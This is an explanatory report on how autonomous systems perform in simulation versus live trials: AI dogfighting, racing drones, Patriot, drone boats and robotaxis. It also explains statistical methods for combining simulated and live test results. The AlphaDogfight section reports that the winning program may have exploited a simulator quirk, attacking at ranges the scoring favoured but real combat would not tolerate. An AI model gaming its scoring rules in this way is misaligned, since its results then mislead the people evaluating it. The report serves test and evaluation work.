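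In August 2020 a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). The match was the finale of the AlphaDogfight Trials, an eight-team competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

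Five fights are a small sample. A program that won only 55% of its fights against Banger would still win five in a row about 5% of the time. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because the runner-up did just as well. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0. Both programs may have been very good, but both also had the advantages the simulator gave them.

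The largest difference was in information. The simulator gave each program its opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise, and the program could send new commands 50 times a second. The organisers designed the display for Banger, the human pilot, to match what the programs received, but he had to read it in a virtual-reality headset while flying. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the contest's organisers at Johns Hopkins University, calls this perfect information unrealistic.

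The scoring rule mattered too. Neither side fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet. An attacker therefore did damage twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750. Two jets that approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cross the whole scoring zone in 1.4 seconds. In that time a program could correct its aim about 70 times, while a human pilot would manage a handful of corrections at best.

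Heron's program attacked its opponent head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In training, American pilots normally may not attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and also prepares pilots for combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. The simulator ended the fight as soon as one aircraft ran out of health, so the program could attack at close range without that risk.

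Whether these were false wins depends on the aircraft. An air force could break training rules in combat, and it might accept a likely collision if the attacker were a cheap drone. The tactic would be far too dangerous for a crewed F-16. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the competition for DARPA, cautioned that the program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact that we weren't thinking about" (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020).

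Banger was also learning. He had watched Heron's earlier fights, and in the fifth fight he survived the opening passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, though he still lost. Five fights were too few to tell whether he would have found a reliable counter with more practice.

### The same kind of software in a real jet

DARPA had planned to try the software on small drones next but went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 AI programs controlled the jet on 12 flights against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving their size.

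The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The two jets began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. No single version of the software therefore flew all 21 flights, and a win rate for the whole campaign would have combined results from many versions.

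The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but even 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible with needing one on up to 13% of flights. The Air Current reports that the jet also has a separate safety system, dating from the 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits, so the clean record reflects the AI and that system together.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the most useful account of what went wrong. Before flying its software, the company, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, expected it to score kills in more than 90% of simulated offensive fights and be killed in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Shield AI used these figures as an entry requirement for a supervised test, whereas the interceptor's company has the same 90% and wants the army to field its drone.

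In early flights, the test pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no numbers. The company doesn't explain the original fault. The real jet may have responded differently from the simulated one, or the simulated fights may have rewarded approaches that no pilot would accept. The rule could work in either case, but without knowing the cause, engineers can't predict where else the fault will appear.

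### Why DARPA would not say who won

Officials kept the score of the 2023 dogfights secret, citing national security. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, gave reporters another reason, saying that asking who won doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*). The programme was meant to find out whether people could safely test and trust such software in a real aircraft.

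His argument is good as far as the score goes. The flights had strict limits, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. The second limit ruled out the close head-on attacks that had won AlphaDogfight and the range at which the simulator awarded the most damage. A live win rate under those rules would be a poor guide to a real fight. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside the programme from comparing the live results with the simulated ones, which is the comparison an official would most like to see.

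The publicly available information comes from remarks. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it fought a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and called the contest roughly even, according to Defense One (2024). Copp reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* (2024) that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. The software, the pilots and the rules had all changed since the earlier 5–0 result, so the roughly even contest does not show a decline.

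The programme seems to have been better at finding errors than at measuring them. Engineers fed flight data back into the simulator, trained the AI again and flew it again. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an X-62A simulator built from such data. Its builders used flight tests to fit a simple model of the jet, including the time delays, at each of several flight conditions, then joined the models together.

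In September 2024 the team tested a different kind of protection, a filter that overrides commands that would take the jet past a safety limit. Human pilots tried to break the limits, and the filter completed all 14 test points, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). With only 14 tests, the true success rate could still be as low as 81%, and the tests did not measure how well an AI fights. But they suggest that a developer can validate a small, fixed safety program more easily than a large learned one.

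### From simulated targets to live sensors

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents, all of which a war would involve. Two projects since then have dealt with parts of the problem.

The first, Have Remy, trained AI programs to dodge missiles. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of them in simplified simulations with randomly varied settings, then moved the best to more realistic simulators. In the autumn of 2025, at least five dodged simulated missiles in a real jet over about six flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. When the jet did something unexpected, engineers could recreate the behaviour in simulation and test a correction within hours.

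Most manoeuvres looked familiar to the crew, but some did not. Once, to go left, the program banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating in their straps. The participants told Aerospace America that the project's measure of success was whether behaviour carried over from simulation to flight, not how many missiles the jet avoided, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. All of them thought the transfer had worked. It is sensible to check this first, because a win rate means little if the aircraft isn't flying as it did in the simulator, but the win rate in flight is still unknown.

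The second project, Have Heat, replaced simulated target data with a real sensor. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared pod that tracked a T-38 training jet, and an AI program used the pod's data to steer towards the jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company doesn't say how many attempts the AI made or how hard the T-38 tried to get away. If all 27 attempts succeeded, the AI's true success rate was probably above 89%, but if it needed 40 attempts, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

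The X-62 will later get a radar, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program had also flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The next flights will involve several aircraft fighting at long range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights, said at the time of the announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in war.

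It took about six years to get from exact simulated positions to live infrared data from one target. The first step, getting the AI to fly a real jet, took a little over two years.

### Drones that race

Drone racing, unlike air combat, has a published score against people in the real world. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained it in simulation and then corrected the simulator with data from real flights (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

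The team corrected two errors in the simulator. The real drone's estimate of its own position drifted in ways the simulator hadn't reproduced, and the drone responded to commands a little differently than in simulation. The team flew the real drone while external cameras recorded its true position, fitted models of both errors, added them to the simulator and continued training there. This method needs far less flying than training in the real world would, and it suits the interceptor well, at least for ordinary flight, but it can only correct errors that occurred in the recorded flights.

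Swift lost ten races, four because it collided with its opponent, four because it collided with a gate, and two because it was slower. It always tried to fly the course as fast as possible, whatever its opponent was doing, and it couldn't recover from a crash as human pilots sometimes did. A simulator that measured only lap times would have missed most of the reasons it lost.

An earlier set of races shows how much sensing can contribute. In June 2022 a learned policy from the same research group beat the same three champions in time trials. According to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), the policy had near-perfect information about its position from external cameras, and shorter delays than the pilots. A drone flying over a supply depot would not have those cameras to track its position.

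Later systems are simpler. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a drone that carried a single camera. *SkyDreamer* (2025) goes further, using one learned system for the whole task, from camera images to flight commands. All these drones fly known courses with fixed gates, which are much easier targets than a moving attack drone.

### How well simulated scores rank real ones

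Robot arms are the only systems covered here for which researchers have repeatedly measured how simulated scores relate to real ones. *RoboWorld*, for example, found a rank correlation of 0.970.

A high correlation partly reflects how different the policies are. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of σ across policies, and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of τ, then the expected correlation is about

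r = τ / √(τ² + σ²).

Suppose σ is 6 percentage points. For a mix of good and bad policies with τ = 25, r is 0.97. For finalists that are all fairly good, with τ = 5, the same simulator gives r = 0.64. An army usually compares finalists, so it should ask how well the simulator ranked systems of similar quality.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify targets and fire at them automatically while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

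The Patriot system did well against ballistic missiles, which it was mainly there to stop. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable one. The system would have earned a nearly perfect score in an evaluation that counted only wins against missiles.

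The British inquiry found that it took a combination of causes to bring down the Tornado. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its classification rules covered such missiles worldwide, when they should have covered only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

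Better simulation would not have helped with some of these problems, because they were already known. The Defense Science Board found that training exercises had shown how poorly the system for identifying friendly aircraft worked, and that nobody had fixed it.

The rarity of these losses is a separate problem. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Even a simulator that reproduced this risk exactly would have only about a 5% chance of showing any such loss in 1,000 simulated sorties. The interceptor's 1,000 engagements would be just as unlikely to reveal an equally rare fault, and they include no friendly aircraft.

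The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Making the same change to an interceptor drone also adds time, and whether the drone launches early enough already depends partly on how long the soldier takes.

### Military drones and drone boats

Newer failures are known mostly from news reports, and the simulation results to compare them with are seldom public. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. L3Harris,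 which supplied autonomy software to the programme, declined to comment on the collision but stood by its product's safety.

As with the connections between a simulator's models, each company could have tested its own part thoroughly and still missed the fault.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril, an American weapons company, stopped responding during another Navy test and sat idle in the water. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 after it crashed and missed targets. Anduril replied that it tests often, fails often and corrects what it finds, and that critics could always point to such failures.

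The reply is fair for the boats. A test that never produces a failure is probably too easy, and an idle boat does much less harm in a Navy exercise than in a war. The reply is weaker for the Altius, because soldiers were depending on the drone by then. Whether a failure is useful or harmful depends largely on whether the people involved know they are taking part in a test.

### Waymo's cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have by far the longest field record of any system discussed here. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that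 were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Both findings can be right. The closures would not have appeared in the crash record, because nobody crashed. The closures also show why a large fleet provides less variety than its mileage suggests. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may notice the mistake, but cars with the same software are likely to misread it in the same way, so one gap can produce several incidents in one place. An army with 200 identical interceptors would have the same weakness.

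An average over hundreds of millions of miles is strong evidence about common situations but much weaker evidence about any one rare situation. The interceptor will never have a record anywhere near that large, so its users will discover problems comparable to the construction closures after they field it.

### Why the results changed

The causes fall into five groups, though one incident often belongs to several.

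| Cause | Where it appeared | Repair or response |
|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics:** the machine moves differently from its model | Swift's response to commands | Corrections fitted to real flights |
| **Sensing:** the machine knows less, or something false | Exact opponent positions in AlphaDogfight; Patriot's misclassified Tornado | Live infrared data on the X-62A; a recommendation for better identification |
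| **Delay:** information or commands arrive late | The racing policy that reacted faster than its human rivals | Time delays built into the X-62A's simulator |
| **Unmodelled events:** something happens that the simulator leaves out | Swift's collisions with opponents; Waymo's construction closure | Wider training and testing; a pause in service |
| **People:** operators or supervisors behave unexpectedly | Patriot's crews; the drone-boat tests | New displays, procedures and training |

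Engineers have fixed errors in dynamics fastest, sometimes between one flight and the next, because these errors are directly visible in flight recorder data. Delay is also easy to measure, but people often underestimate it. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour get 176 feet closer in a tenth of a second, which is more than the 100 feet by which Heron's program sometimes missed its opponents.

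The X-62A programme spent years on sensing. Unmodelled events and people are even harder to account for, because nobody knows in advance which ones to record, and the deadliest failures among these cases involved both. Comparing real and simulated flight paths would not have revealed any of the Patriot losses. For the interceptor, this suggests starting with the cheap flights that validate the airframe, but keeping some of the budget for tests with decoys, friendly aircraft and tired soldiers.

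### Which cases become public

These cases don't support a rule such as "expect to lose 15 points in the real world", because they include only published results, and publication biases the sample in both directions.

Companies announce their successes. Lockheed Martin published a count of 27 intercepts but no list of attempts, and Shield AI described a fault after fixing it. Projects whose software never worked outside the simulator tend to end without publicity. Many systems also reach a live trial only after scoring high in simulation. Some of those scores are too high by chance, so some results fall in the field even when nothing else is wrong, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

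Journalists and investigators, by contrast, tend to focus on failures, since a boat that jumps over another boat is more newsworthy than an uneventful test. Patriot's two losses are far better known than its nine engagements of ballistic missiles. Testers also deliberately look for problems, so systems may fail more often in trials than in ordinary use.

The two biases don't reliably cancel. Suppose 20 drones go from simulation to live trials, where ten work well and ten fail. If companies announce eight of the successes and one of the failures, someone who reads only press releases will conclude that 89% of drones succeed. Someone who reads only newspapers will put the rate at 20% if the papers cover one success and four failures.

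Other results are missing from the sample because they are secret, including the score of the 2023 dogfights. An army has an advantage over outside readers because its contract for the interceptor can require the company to hand over the results of every live flight, including those the company cut short.

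## Combining simulated and live trials into one estimate

Even if the company gives an army every live result, the army still has to decide how many live flights are enough and whether simulated engagements can replace any of them. Both questions have numerical answers, provided the flights are a fair sample of the engagements the interceptor will face.

### How many live wins a claim needs

Suppose the interceptor wins all n of its live engagements. If its real win rate is R and the engagements are independent, the chance of such a streak is Rⁿ. The streak supports a win rate above R, at confidence level C, if a drone that won only R of its engagements would rarely manage it:

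Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln R is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R.

For a 90% win rate at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.105 = 28.4, so the army needs 29 wins. Quality engineers call this formula the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) uses it to show that 59 successes without a failure support 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

| Win rate to support at 95% confidence | Live engagements with no losses | Live engagements with one loss |
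|---|---|---|
| 72% | 10 | 15 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

An interceptor can meet the army's 72% requirement by winning ten test engagements in a row, but a good one can easily fail to do that. A drone that really wins 82% of its engagements would win ten in a row only 14% of the time. To give that drone an 80% chance of passing, the army would need a test of roughly 110 engagements that allows some losses. The 30 engagements calculated earlier are enough only for a drone that really wins 90%.

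The army also has to count every flight. If the company flies five separate series of 29 engagements with a drone that wins 90% of its engagements, it has a 21% chance of at least one perfect series to show the army.

### Correcting the simulated win rate

Suppose the test agency runs 1,000 new simulated engagements and the interceptor wins 900. The agency also flies 50 live engagements, records the wind, light and attacker's route in each, and simulates each one under the recorded conditions. These are the results of the 50 matched trials:

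| | Won in simulator | Lost in simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won live | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Lost live | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The combined estimate is the average over the 1,000 simulated runs plus the average live-minus-simulated difference over the matched trials:

estimate = F̄ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ),

where F̄ is the simulated win rate, n is the number of matched trials, and Yᵢ and Fᵢ are the live and simulated results of trial i (1 for a win and 0 for a loss). The difference is +1 in one trial, −1 in five and 0 in the other 44, so it averages −8 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 90 − 8 = 82%.

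The live flights alone give 80%. The estimates differ because the interceptor won 88% of the matched engagements in the simulator, compared with 90% of the 1,000 simulated engagements. The live flights happened to take place in slightly harder conditions than average, and the combined estimate adjusts for that.

The larger benefit is precision. The differences have a variance of 0.116, so the standard error of the combined estimate is

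√(0.116/50 + 0.09/1,000) = 0.049.

The combined estimate has a one-sided 95% lower bound of 82 − 1.645 × 4.9, or about 74%, which is above the army's 72%. For the live flights alone, the standard error is √(0.16/50) = 0.057 and the lower bound is about 71%, just below the army's figure.

The interceptor passes only narrowly. If it had lost one more live engagement that it won in the simulator, the combined bound would have been 71%. Both bounds also rely on a normal approximation, which is rough when the live and simulated results differ in only six trials. A score interval, which is more accurate for small counts, lowers the combined bound to just over 72% and the live bound to about 69%. The interceptor still passes, but an official would be right to ask for more flights.

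This method doesn't require an accurate simulator. The simulator in the example overstates the win rate by about 8 points, and the live flights correct for that. An equivalence test with a 5-point limit should reject the same simulator.

### Why the gain depends on correlation

The simulator helps only if the simulated drone tends to win and lose the same engagements as the real one. In the example, the correlation between live and simulated results is 0.58. Suppose the totals were the same, with 40 live wins and 44 simulated ones, but the drone won 35 engagements in both, 5 only in the live flights, 9 only in the simulator and 1 in neither. The correlation would then be about zero. The estimate would still be 82%, but its lower bound would fall to 70%, which is lower than the bound from the live flights alone.

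The agency can limit this damage by giving the simulated results less weight:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄ − F̄ₘ),

where Ȳ is the live win rate, F̄ₘ is the simulated win rate on the matched trials, and λ is a weight. With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. Statisticians call the method control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and show that, with the best weight, the variance is

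(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)),

where σ² is the variance of the live results, ρ is the correlation and N is the number of extra simulated runs. For the interceptor, the best weight is about 0.69. The estimate becomes 81% and the lower bound stays near 74%.

The table uses the formula to show how many live flights alone would give an estimate as precise as 50 matched trials combined with simulation.

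| Correlation | With 1,000 extra simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.58 | 74 | 76 |
| 0.74 | 104 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 356 | 513 |

At the interceptor's correlation of 0.58, unlimited simulation would save only two more live flights than the first 1,000 runs. The test would shrink from roughly 110 live engagements to about 75, which is a useful reduction but still leaves most of the live testing in place.

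Recording results only as wins and losses also limits the correlation. If a drone wins 80% of the live engagements and 88% of the simulated ones, the correlation can't exceed 0.74, because the live and simulated results must differ in at least 8% of engagements. The agency could raise the correlation by running each matched engagement 100 times in the simulator and using the share of wins, which removes most of the random variation in the simulated results. It would need to do the same for the simulated engagements that have no live match.

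### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the same idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. People might classify a small sample of galaxies by eye while a program classifies the rest. The small sample corrects the program's errors, and the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the program works. For the interceptor, the live flights are the measurements and the simulator makes the predictions.

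A later version chooses the weight λ from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this version is guaranteed to improve on using the measurements alone only for large samples, although its developers wrote that it always does. With few measurements, the estimated weight is unreliable. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for n = 50 flights. The threshold rises to 0.21 if testers split the flights in half and use each half to choose the weight for the other.

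An uninformative simulator raises the variance by only about 4% for 50 flights split this way. Misleading confidence intervals are a bigger concern. If testers use the same flights to choose the weight and calculate the interval, the usual formula gives a narrower interval than live data alone, even when the estimate is worse. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues on protein data, with 20 measurements, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The agency should therefore choose the weight before the flights or split the data.

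### Results from robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the paired method on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 matched trials and hundreds of extra simulated trials, and scored partial as well as complete successes. Their intervals are valid for small samples and don't rely on a normal approximation.

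| Control policy and test | Correlation | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The last two rows describe the same policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others in both reality and simulation, which seems to have produced most of the correlation. With that position removed, the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences among the rest. The interceptor's testers could make the same mistake by measuring the correlation over noon and dusk flights together, then relying on it for a test held only at noon.

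The guarantee also depends on how the researchers chose the objects. They drew most of the extra simulated objects from an existing library of 3D models, filtered to resemble the 120 real ones. If the library's objects were easier to grasp, the correction from the real objects would not remove that difference.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, concludes from this work that the data should be combined only if the live-minus-simulated differences vary less than the live results. The interceptor meets this condition, because the differences have a variance of 0.116 and the live results have a variance of 0.16.

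Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by much more in a study of driving. Luo and colleagues matched 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions and added 781 simulated drives. The real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and it would have taken 807 real drives to match the precision of the combined estimate. But the simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive, and distance is a continuous measure. A simulator of attacks that haven't happened yet is unlikely to do as well.

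For their four-legged robot, by contrast, simulation reduced the variance by only 0.3%, with 200 matched trials and a correlation of 0.07. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a program that predicted the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. According to the paper, matching the improvement would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the 50 training pairs, because the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to roughly 12 extra tests.

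Simulation can also reduce the number of live flights without entering the estimate. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several robot policies from live trials and concentrates on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The method can use an earlier ranking, which might come from a simulator, to decide what to test first. A poor ranking wastes trials but doesn't weaken the statistical guarantee. It needed up to 50% fewer live trials than other rigorous methods. An army choosing between several interceptors might prefer this approach because it doesn't have to trust the simulated scores.

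### What the estimate assumes

Careless matching mainly makes the estimate less precise. If the testers record the wind badly, the simulated results correlate less with the live ones, and the lower bound falls. A systematic difference between the matched simulations and the rest is worse because it biases the estimate. Suppose the agency simulates the 50 matched engagements with real gusts but the other 1,000 in smooth air, and smooth air adds 5 points to the simulated win rate. The correction doesn't remove those 5 points, so the combined estimate is 5 points too high.

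The live trials and the extra simulated runs must both represent the engagements the interceptor will face in the field. Suppose the simulated win rates are 95% against slow attackers and 70% against fast ones, and the real rates are 90% and 50%. If one attacker in five is fast, the real average is 82%, as in the example. But if the test range has only slow target drones, the measured error is 5 points instead of 8, and the estimate is 85%.

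Testers can deliberately fly extra engagements against fast attackers, as long as they estimate the error for each attacker type separately and then weight it by the expected mix. But they can't pool flights chosen because they looked interesting. Luo and colleagues list this kind of selection as a limitation of their own analysis.

The flights must also be independent. If the agency flies ten engagements on each of five days, engagements on the same day share weather and perhaps a badly adjusted camera. If differences from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 50 flights provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. The combined lower bound then falls to about 71%, below the requirement.

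All the results must come from the same software version. If the live flights used version 2.3 and the simulated runs used 2.4, the correction mixes the simulator's error with the effect of the update.

Results from older versions of a system can still help in a limited way. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a program on results from five earlier versions of a driving policy to predict how the latest version would perform. They then corrected its predictions with 200 results, all from the latest version, which reduced the variance by 38.4% compared with using those 200 results alone. The "real" results came from a more detailed simulation, so the reduction on actual roads may differ.

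Finally, the estimate assumes that the enemy will not change tactics. If the enemy learns to turn late, the 1,000 simulated runs and the 50 flights will not represent the attackers the system will face.

### Rare catastrophic failures

Unlike a missed attacker, which is one loss among many, an interceptor that flies into a barracks could end the programme. Suppose the army will accept such an accident in no more than one launch in 10,000. By the success-run formula, it would need about 30,000 live launches without one to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit.

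The same calculation requires far more live testing for driverless cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing at 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that existing test fleets would need decades, and sometimes centuries, to drive the distances required. Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles without a driver, close to the 275 million, but they drove most of those miles after the company had put them into service.

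One objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, argues that developers take many precautions before a vehicle is used, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. This is fair, since a small, well-tested program that stops the interceptor from entering the airspace around the barracks could justify more confidence than thousands of flights. But the army then needs evidence that the program works, including when the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong.

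The paired estimate can't fill this gap, and it can be dangerously misleading here. If none of the 50 matched trials includes an accident, either live or simulated, every difference between the live and simulated results is zero. The formula then assigns no uncertainty to the correction and returns the simulator's accident rate with a tiny margin of error, even though 50 flights without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 6%.

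Ordinary simulation is also inefficient, because 1,000 random engagements would probably miss a one-in-10,000 accident, just as they would have missed the Patriot losses. Importance sampling deals with this by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reducing the weight of each result to compensate:

P(accident) = Σ P(accident | x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x),

where x is a set of conditions, p(x) is how often it occurs in the field and q(x) is how often testers simulate it. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* uses this method to estimate accident rates in traffic.

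Suppose a low sun shines directly into the interceptor's camera in one engagement in 1,000. The interceptor hits the barracks in one in ten of those engagements, and only in those. If testers put the low sun in half of 1,000 simulated runs, they should see about 50 hits. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a hit, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary random simulation would need more than 500,000 runs for the same precision.

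*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones whose probabilities are easier to estimate. Testers might first estimate how often the interceptor comes within 200 metres of the barracks, then how often those flights come within 100 metres, and so on until impact. If each of four steps has a probability of one in ten, the accident rate is one in 10,000, and a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate it. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables are a major limitation.

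Other methods search for failures directly. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulations where another vehicle cut in front of the truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed.

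A learning program that chose the errors to cause crashes succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs, though most of its crashes followed similar patterns. Another method, which looked for more likely and more varied errors, caused nine crashes in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of these, and the other five pointed to faults in the truck's planning software.

Neither percentage is an accident rate, because both methods deliberately chose errors that cause crashes. Even a correctly weighted rate would depend on how often such errors occur, and the researchers assumed a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring one. For the interceptor, if the low sun is ten times as common as the testers think, the real accident rate is one in 1,000.

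Rare-event simulation is most useful when it finds conditions that make a rare accident common enough to check in live trials. The army can estimate how often the low sun occurs during an attack from the depot's location, weather records and likely attack routes. It can then fly the interceptor into a low sun over an empty range, with an outline on the ground in place of the barracks. If 29 such flights all stay clear of the outline, the accident rate in those conditions is below one in ten at 95% confidence. If the low sun affects only one engagement in 1,000, it causes an accident in fewer than one launch in 10,000. Showing this with ordinary flights would take about 30,000 without an accident, but the 29 flights test only the one cause that the testers knew to look for.

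## Deciding to field: limits, monitoring and untestable cases

Suppose the interceptor's combined estimate survives scrutiny, at 82% with a lower bound of 74%. An official still has to decide whether to field the drone now, test it further, or field it within limits.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on this choice is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through verification, validation and realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever acquisition route they take. The tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon

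- works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes practical countermeasures;
- finishes each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else breaks it off or asks an operator;
- is robust enough to keep failures unlikely and their consequences small.

The company's 900 wins against scripted attackers don't meet the first condition. The directive gives no number for "sufficient", but the standard depends on the harm an unintended attack could do. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not avoiding all risk by never firing.

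Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the test results, the operators' training and controls, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended.

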